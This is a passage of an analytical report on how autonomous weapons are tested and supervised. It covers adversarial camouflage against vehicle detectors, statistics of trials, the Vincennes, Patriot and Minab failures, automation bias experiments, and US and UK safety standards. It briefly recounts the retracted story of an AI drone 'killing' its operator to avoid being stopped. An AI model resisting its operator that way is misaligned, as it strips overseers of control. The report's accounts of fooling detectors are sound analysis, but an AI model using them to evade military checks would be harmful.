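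Both experiments were about hiding vehicles. If the munition misses a camouflaged tank, the brigade loses an attack, but the munition does not mistake the bus for a tank. An enemy who wanted to discredit the weapon would try to cause that mistake, and neither experiment measured how easy it would be.

Different models can share a weakness, so the mixed force suggested earlier would give less protection than it appears to. Fang and colleagues' camouflage also worked against detectors they had not used to create it. Shaya repeated the radar experiment with a second network, which had learned from about 180,000 radar images before it was trained on the vehicles. This network relied on the background even more than the first, and its accuracy in unfamiliar scenes was 16.8 per cent.

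Shared faults also mean that a test proves less than the number of trials suggests. Suppose testers fly 30 copies of the munition over each of 100 scenes and see no failures. They have 3,000 results, but if the copies always behave alike, just 100 of those results are independent. That is enough to rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. *Physical AI* gives a similar warning about robot trials that share a setup or an operator.

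### Interactions and updates

Two components that each work properly alone can fail when combined. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, detectors sometimes lost a drone abruptly when the camera automatically adjusted its contrast. If the base gun's first shots produced bright flashes, a similar adjustment might hide the next drone. Interactions between whole systems are even harder to test because there are so many possible combinations. Ten systems around one base make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that integration tests cannot detect every behaviour that emerges when systems are combined.

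Analysts can find some of these problems on paper. The guidebook describes a 2023 case study of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the mandatory safety processes, a team of experts examined how its software, other systems and human controllers affected one another. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, such as ambiguous handovers between human and machine, and these led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

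Updates also complicate testing, because retraining can have the side effects described earlier. After Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on drone pictures of Chinese cities and suburbs, the detectors did better on the 654 military frames filmed from the air but worse on the 2,662 filmed from the ground. A test using only the aerial frames would have missed the decline.

The Department of Defense manual notes that the same training data can produce different models on different runs, so repeating the training exactly does not guarantee the same weapon. The manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

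Testers can run an updated model on a million stored pictures overnight and catch many losses of ability. But repeating 2,995 live trials at ten flights a day would take about 300 days, and updates arrive every few weeks. Testers will therefore have to assume that most of the old live results still hold. That assumption is easier to defend after a change to the engine controls than after a change to the recognition model.

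### The weapon, its user and its setting

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war, argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that reliability is a property of a weapon, its user and its setting together, not of the weapon alone. A rifle that hardly ever jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who keeps sand out of it will have less trouble than a beginner.

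Wood also discusses missiles that home in on radar stations and jammers. They generally attack the strongest radio source in view and cannot distinguish civilian sources from military ones. If someone fires one of these missiles in an area with both, it may hit a civilian source even while working as designed. Wood blames the user, who should have known about this limitation.

The user can account for much of the risk. Suppose the vehicle hunter mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank. If there is no real tank for it to find first, the risk of a wrongful attack is 1 per cent in a square with one civilian vehicle and about 33 per cent in a square with forty. If a hurried staff chooses the busy square for one launch in 20, the average risk is 2.6 per cent, and most of it comes from those launches. Testers would miss this if they tested the munition without the people who plan its missions.

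A manufacturer could use Wood's argument to blame the user or the setting for every failure. An army can prevent this by writing down the user, task and conditions before the tests begin. If the munition attacks a bus while the brigade is using it within those conditions, the failure counts against the munition. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* similarly treats defining the weapon's operating environments as part of testing. It also recommends comparing the weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job, and using tests to build calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its performance in the situation at hand justifies.

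### Finding faults is what tests are for

In June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation because the operator could stop it from attacking. No such simulation had taken place, and the officer who described it later said it was a thought experiment. Critics of autonomous weapons still cited the story as a warning. Wood (2023) argues in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that even a true story would have been no reason to abandon such weapons, because testers look for dangerous behaviour so that engineers can remove it before anyone's life is at risk. If every bad result leads to calls to cancel a project, developers will have a reason to hide them.

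This is a good answer to people who treat any test failure as proof that the technology is hopeless, but it doesn't help with faults that testers miss. Wood gives the example of six F-22 fighters that lost their navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007, a fault that no number of test flights over Nevada would have revealed.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) takes this objection further. It argues that nobody can fully anticipate or measure the behaviour that emerges in these systems, and that their accuracy declines over time. Wood accepts that testing is never really complete, because enemies keep looking for ways to undermine a weapon. He and the critics disagree mainly about whether the remaining risk can be acceptable, and testing cannot settle that question.

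### Which error rates tests can establish

Live trials can establish error rates down to roughly one in 1,000 for a narrow task in conditions that testers can reproduce. The base gun is a good candidate because the base's own drones already fly home through the air it guards. Testers can leave the gun unloaded and record when it would have fired. Twenty returning drones a night would give 3,000 results in 150 nights, at the right place and in varied weather. Results from the same night are not fully independent, so the testers should continue for longer than the formula suggests. Learning about the medical helicopter would take much longer, because if it crosses twice a week, 299 crossings take almost three years.

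Testers can use stored pictures to establish error rates of one in 10,000 or lower, but only for scenes like those in their collection. Simulation and proof can cover even rarer failures in fixed rules, such as the gun's range limit, as long as the radar supplies correct positions.

Tests can show how often the vehicle hunter confuses a bus with a tank in the terrain, weather and viewing angles testers have tried. Testers can also stage surrenders. If the munition held its fire in all 299 staged scenes, they could be fairly confident that it would attack in fewer than one in 100 scenes of that kind. But a real crew might surrender in a way the actors did not think of.

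No practical number of live trials can show that a complete weapon makes a wrongful attack less than once in a million encounters. Testers also cannot establish in advance how often the weapon will be wrong against an enemy who has studied it for a year, because that depends on what the enemy discovers. They can hire people to try to deceive it and report how often the attempts succeed, but the result covers only the tricks those people thought of.

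## Whether human approval and supervision prevent wrongful attacks

Tests miss some errors, so many people count on a human to catch them in combat. Brose expects operators not to use machines they distrust, the Pentagon's directive says designers should leave room for human judgement, and Asaro wants a person to decide on every attack. All three positions depend on the assumption that a person who approves or watches attacks will stop some of the wrongful ones.

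Incidents from 1988, 2003 and 2026 show how human approval and supervision can fail to prevent wrongful attacks. The failure rate can't be estimated from these incidents, because when an operator rightly refuses to fire, there is no wreckage and rarely an inquiry.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

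Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the shootdown in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. The airliner headed towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. When the ship's captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat, he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

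A crew member detected an identification signal that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator had set the equipment to listen at the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the target automatically, so the equipment may have picked up another aircraft's signal. One officer suggested that the contact might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

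Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. Three others supported the sailor, though investigators could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

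Aegis collected accurate data, but the crew expected an attack and misread the data to fit that expectation. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

People therefore did not trust a machine too much in this case. A program that compared successive altitudes would have detected that the aircraft was climbing. But Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so a system set to fire automatically on unidentified aircraft approaching the ship might also have destroyed the airliner.

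Crowe defended Rogers, arguing that knowing the correct altitude would probably not have changed the captain's decision, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, the captain's approval gave the passengers little protection, because he had no time to get the kind of evidence that could have saved them.

Crowe recommended considering a display that would show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also expected changes to the displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators. Both measures would help people make better firing decisions without giving those decisions to the machine.

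### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the software tracks and classifies objects, but a person gives the order to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at objects that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

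In March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the threats Iraq posed or on recognising false alarms.

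The crew also had few ways to check the classification. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic. The battery's equipment for the main encrypted system that identifies friendly aircraft was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted backup, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. An operator who doubted the classification could therefore probably have prevented the attack by holding fire a little longer, even without working out what the object was.

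In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready" but did not order them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it could fire once the launchers were ready. The people in charge could have prevented the attack but did not realise they were allowing it.

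John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, counted eleven engagements by US Patriot units in that war, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties among up to 60 Patriot units. The units therefore had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, while enemy missiles were rare. The vehicle hunter has the same problem when most of the vehicles in its square are civilian.

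Hawley argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it is unrealistic to expect people to watch a screen for long, uneventful periods and then intervene expertly within seconds. Routine drills made crews good at operating the system but did not teach them when to doubt it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other reports give 123 children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public account relies heavily on anonymous officials.

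The data error is the best-established part of the case. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed the school walled off from the compound, with its own entrances and a playground, but the main targeting database still listed a military site. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* attributes the outdated data behind the coordinates to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

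The role of AI is less clear, and no published evidence shows that any AI system chose the school. US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, the American company Palantir's targeting and planning program. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture, matched American units to targets and proposed ways to strike them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

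*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that the compound probably came from a list of fixed targets that people compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for missing the school. He thought AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search or a closer comparison of images could have revealed it.

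Later accounts of the Pentagon's investigation are more critical of how people used the software. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, officials said in a Bloomberg report summarised in the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. After the attack, the company built tools to look for faults in the data.

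These accounts can all be true. People may have put the school on the target list years ago, and the staff who reviewed the list in February may have checked it less carefully because they thought software was checking it too.

The military had a procedure for human approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans kept the final decision about what to attack and when. According to Albergotti, military lawyers usually scrutinise the target list, and reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did this for Minab.

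A second reviewer adds much less protection when both reviewers use the same record. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of bad targets independently will together miss only 1 per cent, but they may still miss close to 10 per cent if both see only the same faulty record. At Minab, the information that could have corrected the record was in a system the reviewers apparently did not see.

They were also short of time. Officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One team that spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need almost seven days without a break. Many teams shared the work and much of the list predated the war, so outsiders cannot tell how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

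The Pentagon had also removed a possible independent check. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 programme that called for real-time maps of where civilians were and closer analysis of risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Their view doesn't prove that it would have saved the school, but the reviewers lacked evidence such as a map of civilian sites from another source.

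A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The US government denies this.

People had selected the site before the missiles flew there, so the strike is strong evidence about whether human approval prevents wrongful attacks, but little evidence of how well an autonomous weapon would choose targets. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

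### Too much trust and too little

Operators with poorly calibrated trust may rely on a machine too much or too little. Suppose the base gun identifies 99 per cent of objects correctly on clear nights but only 80 per cent in heavy rain. An operator whose trust is well calibrated lets it fire on a clear night and checks the camera before each shot in the rain. Letting it fire freely in the rain would be relying on it too much. If twenty drones come on a clear night and the operator insists on checking each one, he is relying on the gun too little, and most of the drones will get through.

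Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, leads to over-reliance. In a chapter of *Human, Machine, War* (2025), edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes it as operators handing their responsibilities to their tools. The Tornado's destruction fits this description, as do the reported expectations of Maven. Brose hopes that testing will build trust, but trust can also come from habit or from a busy person's need for the machine to be right.

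Pfaff draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. Suppose an old version of the base gun proposes ten wrong shots in every 1,000, and its alert operator stops eight of them, so two go ahead. A new version proposes two wrong shots in every 1,000, but the operator no longer expects errors and stops one in ten of them. An average of 1.8 wrong shots then go ahead, almost as many as before, although the software proposes a fifth as many.

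These invented numbers illustrate why Pfaff thinks reliability alone is the wrong target, though they don't justify keeping a bad machine to hold its operator's attention. To judge how well people and software fit together, he wants armed forces to ask whether the software presents relevant facts clearly and whether the team reaches plausible explanations and changes its mind in response to feedback.

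Pfaff thinks reliability tests suit software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the answer and retrain a model that gets it wrong. He thinks they work much less well for software that plans operations or predicts what an enemy will do, because nobody can verify a prediction in advance and a good plan can still fail. The vehicle hunter's camera therefore still needs a measured error rate. Pfaff's objection to reliability tests applies more directly to command software that predicts where the tanks will be and recommends the square to search. He doesn't set a pass mark for fit, so officials would have to decide how good a team must be.

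### What experiments have measured

Experiments can help show who over-relies on machines and when. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects people's willingness to follow its advice. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers varied how competent they said the analyst or system was.

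In one experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators worse at judging when to trust the machine, if it taught them what the machine can do but not how it fails. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described. The participants were members of the public at a screen, so the experiment does not show how often a trained air-defence crew would make the same mistake.

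*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) examines how a robot's advice affects people's decisions to fire, a question closer to human approval. Participants briefly saw a series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. They were right about 70 per cent of the time before hearing the robot's advice and about half the time afterwards.

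In that experiment, the human had useful information of their own and disregarded it. Operators could record a judgement before seeing the machine's, but Holbrook's participants did this and still deferred to it. It might work better if a disagreement automatically stopped the attack until someone had looked again. Students and online volunteers in a simulation may defer more readily than soldiers who know the consequences are real.

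*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a survey experiment on officers' attitudes. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many of whom had combat experience, and randomly assigned each to one of five scenarios. One scenario gave no details about how the military would use an AI system. The other four varied whether the system served tactical or strategic decisions and whether humans or machines oversaw it. The officers then rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five.

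Compared with the scenario without details, officers' trust in AI was 18.8 per cent lower when machines oversaw strategic decisions and 10.5 per cent lower when humans did. Support for AI in tactical decisions under machine oversight was about 6.5 per cent higher, and officers supported that use significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a trust paradox and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept ways of fighting they have doubts about.

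This is a problem for anyone relying on distrustful operators to leave an unreliable weapon switched off. Officers who worried about falling behind other countries also tended to trust AI more, although a rival's progress has no bearing on whether one's own weapon works. More educated officers tended to trust it less. In another, ongoing study, Lushenko found that officers' trust also depended on factors such as precision, protection of civilians and human oversight.

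His sample did not represent the whole US military, and the officers rated descriptions rather than using weapons. The survey therefore shows what they were willing to endorse, but not whether they would notice a misidentified helicopter. None of these three studies measured how many wrongful attacks a trained crew prevents with its real equipment, which is what an army would most need to know.

### Learning to trust the X-62A

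The US Air Force has had a better experience with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began flying it with AI in December 2022. In September 2023 the AI fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour.

The programme had started in simulation, where an AI pilot beat an experienced human 5–0 in a 2020 contest, partly through head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. Engineers had to make the AI follow those rules before letting it fight in a real aircraft. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to more dangerous head-on encounters. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

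Safety pilots sat in the cockpit throughout and could disconnect the AI. DARPA reported that they did not have to during the dogfights. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft while AI flew it. His flight showed his confidence, but a passenger's confidence is weak evidence that an aircraft is safe.

In related flights in a smaller jet, DARPA's researchers tried to measure pilots' trust in AI by watching where they looked. The pilots had another task while AI appeared to control the aircraft, and a pilot who kept glancing outside to check on it probably did not trust it much. Researchers could use the same method with the base gun's operators. If the operators looked at the camera no more often in rain than on a clear night, their trust would probably be poorly calibrated.

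The X-62A's safety pilots had nearly ideal conditions for supervising the AI. They could feel the aircraft turn, see the other plane, recognise a dangerous manoeuvre from long experience and take over at once. The team also gave the AI more freedom in steps, and a bad manoeuvre would be obvious immediately, so engineers could fix its cause before the next flight.

The vehicle hunter has none of this once its link fails. The X-62A also carried out no real attacks, and its AI did not have to work out whether the other aircraft was civilian. The programme is good evidence that people can safely develop AI that flies aggressively near other aircraft, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI can choose a lawful target. By the formula in the section on testing, even 21 flights without any intervention would rule out only intervention rates above about 13 per cent per flight.

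### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors need time to review a target, but that time helps only if they have information to check. Reviewers of fixed targets in Iran normally had a day or more, compared with a minute for the Patriot crew, yet a school stayed on the target list. The five-second minimum proposed for autonomous attacks would therefore address only part of the problem. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators now have extremely little time to review targets, and that mistakes will follow.

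At least some of a supervisor's information should come from a source the machine doesn't use. At the air base, the operator could have a camera, the flight plans of the base's own drones and a telephone line to the medical helicopter's dispatcher. A screen with a red box and the word "hostile" would mostly show the operator how the software had already classified the target. If a brigade can still communicate with the vehicle hunter, the operator should see the live picture and not just a confidence score.

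The communication link between the supervisor and the weapon must work in both directions and be fast enough for the supervisor to stop an attack. The weapon also needs a rule for what to do if the link fails. A munition that abandons its attack when it loses contact keeps the decision with a human but may be useless against an enemy with jammers. One that continues has only the supervision it received before the link failed, and testers should evaluate it on that basis.

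The number of weapons per operator also matters. Suppose each munition with a working link sends an approval request every ten minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to check it properly. Four munitions would take up two minutes in every ten, leaving time for a second look, while twenty would take up all ten. In practice, requests bunch together because several munitions detect the same column of vehicles at once. The operator would therefore fall behind well before the number reached twenty, and the easiest way to catch up would be to check each request less carefully.

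Operators also need practice in overruling an automated system. Kahn writes that regulators, airlines and manufacturers in commercial aviation have spent decades fitting automation to well-trained pilots. Even so, the 737 Max had two fatal crashes after Boeing introduced an automated system without giving pilots enough notice, training or guidance on how to override it. Frequent updates to a munition could leave its operators similarly unprepared.

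Airport screening machines sometimes insert a false image of a weapon among the images of real bags, which keeps staff alert and measures how often they miss one. Trainers could test gun operators in a similar way. With the base gun unloaded, they could add a false track that the software labels as an attack drone but the camera shows to be a helicopter. They could then compare how often the operator stops the gun with how often the operator blocks a shot at a genuine attacker.

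For human approval to help prevent wrongful attacks, commanders would have to treat reasonable refusals to fire as part of the operator's job. An operator who expects blame for letting a drone through, but not for a mistaken shot that the system recommended, has a reason to approve shots when in doubt.

### Repairing a weak check or removing it

Human approval protects people best when someone can see what the machine cannot interpret and has time to act on it. An operator watching the vehicle hunter's live picture may notice a crew climbing out with their hands up. Delay usually does little harm in that situation, so the operator can refuse whenever the picture is unclear. Approval is close to a formality when an operator approves twenty shots in thirty seconds from a screen that only repeats the software's classification.

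Some supporters of autonomy would remove the person in the second case. They have a good argument for the base gun, but it has to rest on more than the weakness of the human check. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them wrongful, and the operator catches only two. Removing the operator would still add two wrongful attacks. Now suppose the operator also blocks ten lawful attacks. The army has probably lost little if those were shots at tanks in a field, but if they were shots at drones about to hit a barracks, blocking them may lead to more deaths than the check prevents.

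Many weak checks can also be fixed. Crowe suggested a clearer altitude display, the Army could have delivered the Patriot crew's communications equipment in time, and someone could have connected the 2019 note about Minab to the targeting database. Removing human approval would not have fixed any of these faults, because an autonomous system with the same partial picture of the air traffic or the same outdated database would have started from the same errors.

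Human approval also limits how quickly a fault can cause wrongful attacks. A person who needs 20 seconds for each attack can approve at most 180 an hour, while software may propose thousands. The person may not understand the fault, but can still notice after a few strikes that something is odd. This protection disappears if officers approve targets in batches.

A weak human check can be harmful because other people may rely on it. Engineers may accept a higher error rate if they expect an operator to catch the errors, while the operator assumes that the engineers have already dealt with them. Officials who decide when a weapon may fire should therefore rely on human approval only to the extent that trials with real operators show it catches errors. If operators almost never catch planted errors in these trials, the weapon needs to meet the standard for firing without approval, even if a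 person still approves each attack.

Armies can learn whether a check works only if they also investigate the results of attacks. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions and that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

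## What evidence each level of authority should require

Trials can measure how often a weapon attacks something it shouldn't, but people still have to decide what error rate is acceptable. Anthropic and the Pentagon had no shared basis for deciding whether current AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, a comment from the British technology trade body techUK.

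Reviewers could require that a weapon perform as well as a trained soldier, that it beat the best available alternative, or that its error rate stay below a fixed limit. The same weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### As good as a soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument for comparing machines with soldiers. As Pfaff (2020) summarises it in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, robots should break the laws of war less often because they often know more about their surroundings than soldiers do and don't feel fear for their own survival, anger, a desire for revenge or misplaced loyalty. Ferguson, in *Ghost in the Machine*, quotes Arkin's view that robots could "be capable of performing more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers". If Arkin is right, an army that refuses to use such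 robots is accepting extra victims.

The argument is strongest for crimes and for mistakes made in panic. A munition would not kill to avenge a friend, and the stress that distorted the Vincennes crew's reading of their data would not affect it. But Ramos's platoon in Khost acted on reports that all agreed, and calmer soldiers might have done the same.

Lacking emotion also doesn't give a weapon the understanding of context that Ramos emphasised. In Pfaff's example, children with knives run at soldiers, but they may be Sikh children at play, carrying traditional daggers.

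Arkin's argument is about what robots could become, so each weapon still needs its own evidence. Pfaff would limit the use of weapons that no operator can stop to situations where commanders can trust them to perform at least as well as human soldiers.

### Better than the alternative, or below a limit

The right comparison for an autonomous munition is often a person working with software, rather than an unaided soldier, because armies can use that combination too. If an operator who checks the munition's image makes fewer mistakes than either the operator or the munition alone, removing the operator increases mistakes, even if the munition makes fewer than an unaided soldier. Other alternatives include artillery, a patrol and not attacking.

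A fixed limit is the easiest standard to apply because testers can check whether a weapon meets it without knowing how well anyone else performs. But it does not account for what happens if the army goes without the weapon.

The invented figures below show how the verdicts can differ. An error is an attack on a civilian vehicle or friendly drone that the weapon has examined. The fixed limit is 1 error in 1,000.

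| Weapon and its error rate | As good as a soldier? | Better than the best alternative? | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle hunter now: 3 in 100 | Yes (soldiers: 4 in 100) | No (operator checking its picture: 1 in 100) | No |
| Vehicle hunter with better software: 1 in 2,000 | Yes | No (operator with the same software: 1 in 10,000) | Yes |
| Base gun facing twenty drones: 1 in 500 | Yes (gunners: 1 in 100) | Yes (waiting for approval lets fourteen attackers through) | No |

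The fixed limit would allow the vehicle hunter to fire without an operator once it had better software, even though an operator would prevent four out of five of its remaining mistakes. The same limit would ban the base gun, even though more people would probably die from the ban than from the gun's mistakes.

The verdicts on the vehicle hunter also assume a working link to the operator. If the enemy jams that link, the brigade can no longer rely on the operator and has to compare the munition with artillery or with waiting. An officer who wants to use the munition will be tempted to leave waiting out of the comparison.

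An error rate per vehicle can also mislead, because machines may examine far more vehicles than soldiers do. Soldiers who misjudge 4 in 100 civilian vehicles and see 40 will wrongly attack one or two. Munitions that misjudge 3 in 100 and examine 400 will wrongly attack twelve.

It seems best to use the standards together. Reviewers could set a strict limit for errors that kill people and a looser one for the loss of a friendly drone. They could also require the weapon to perform better than the best available alternative. Matching an unaided soldier would then be a minimum.

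### The missing figures on human error

Two of the three standards depend on knowing how often people are wrong, and armies mostly don't know. The 2003 Patriot record shows why. Two of the eleven US engagements hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Against the 41,000 coalition sorties, the rate was about 1 in 20,000. Both figures are correct, so a company could cite whichever made its machine look better.

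For soldiers on the ground, even the raw counts are missing. Nobody records the civilian cars that a patrol looked at and left alone, and a wrongful attack is recorded only if someone investigates. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists standardised reporting and data management as parts of the Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm, which has since been abandoned.

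An army could put soldiers and machines through the same staged scenes. If soldiers are wrong 4 times in 100 and the machine 3 times, testers would have to run each through about 5,300 scenes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Soldiers on a range know that nobody is trying to kill them, so they would probably do better there than in combat, which makes the comparison unfair to the machine.

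### How the US safety standard sets the rigour

Armed forces already have ways to match evidence to risk without knowing human error rates. The main American one is MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The standard treats historical data as a way to estimate the probability of failure for hardware but not for a software function. For software, it therefore combines the harm a failure could cause with the degree of control the software has.

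Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), engineers start with a hazard, such as the base gun firing at the medical helicopter, and judge how much control the software has over it and how severe the result could be. These two judgements give an index from 1 to 5, which sets how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software.

A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, and marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work. Anything smaller is negligible.

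| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can reliably detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in, or an operator must act at once on a display | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone else must complete the command, or uses the software's information for a critical decision, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
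| Influential: the software informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. They can skip the code analysis at index 2, and both the code and design analysis at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires nothing further.

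Both hypothetical weapons could kill someone by mistake, so the catastrophic column applies. The vehicle hunter with a jammed link is autonomous in this sense and gets index 1. The base gun is semi-autonomous if its operator can stop it in time, but it also gets index 1. A programme therefore cannot reduce its safety work by promising that someone will watch the gun.

If a person must approve each shot and the system has independent backups, the index falls to 2. Software that only advises may get the same index. A screen that labels a track "hostile" informs a decision to kill, so it belongs in the redundant row rather than the influential one, and that seems right after Minab.

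The standard also ranks safety measures by effectiveness, with removing the hazard by design first and procedures and training last. For catastrophic hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. A mechanical stop that keeps the gun from pointing at the houses is therefore better than an order not to shoot that way.

The table sets how much work a programme must do but not what results it must achieve. A programme that leaves index 1 tasks undone must record a high risk. The programme manager can then pay for the missing work or, with the agreement of the weapon's users, ask a higher authority to accept the risk. Reading the code also shows little about a trained recognition model.

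A 2023 amendment added civilian harm to MIL-STD-882E, but Hales's list of the changes includes none to the software table. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering a new edition. A standards catalogue still lists the amended version, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the most current. The US Air Force (2026) referred to MIL-STD-882E in a supplement dated 1 May.

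### The UK's rules for dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", but it provides no scale for measuring confidence or reliance. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, a team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. The team may also use a target called "globally at least equivalent". Read literally, that target would allow a weapon that performs better than soldiers overall but is worse at recognising ambulances, so reviewers would need separate figures for the worst errors.

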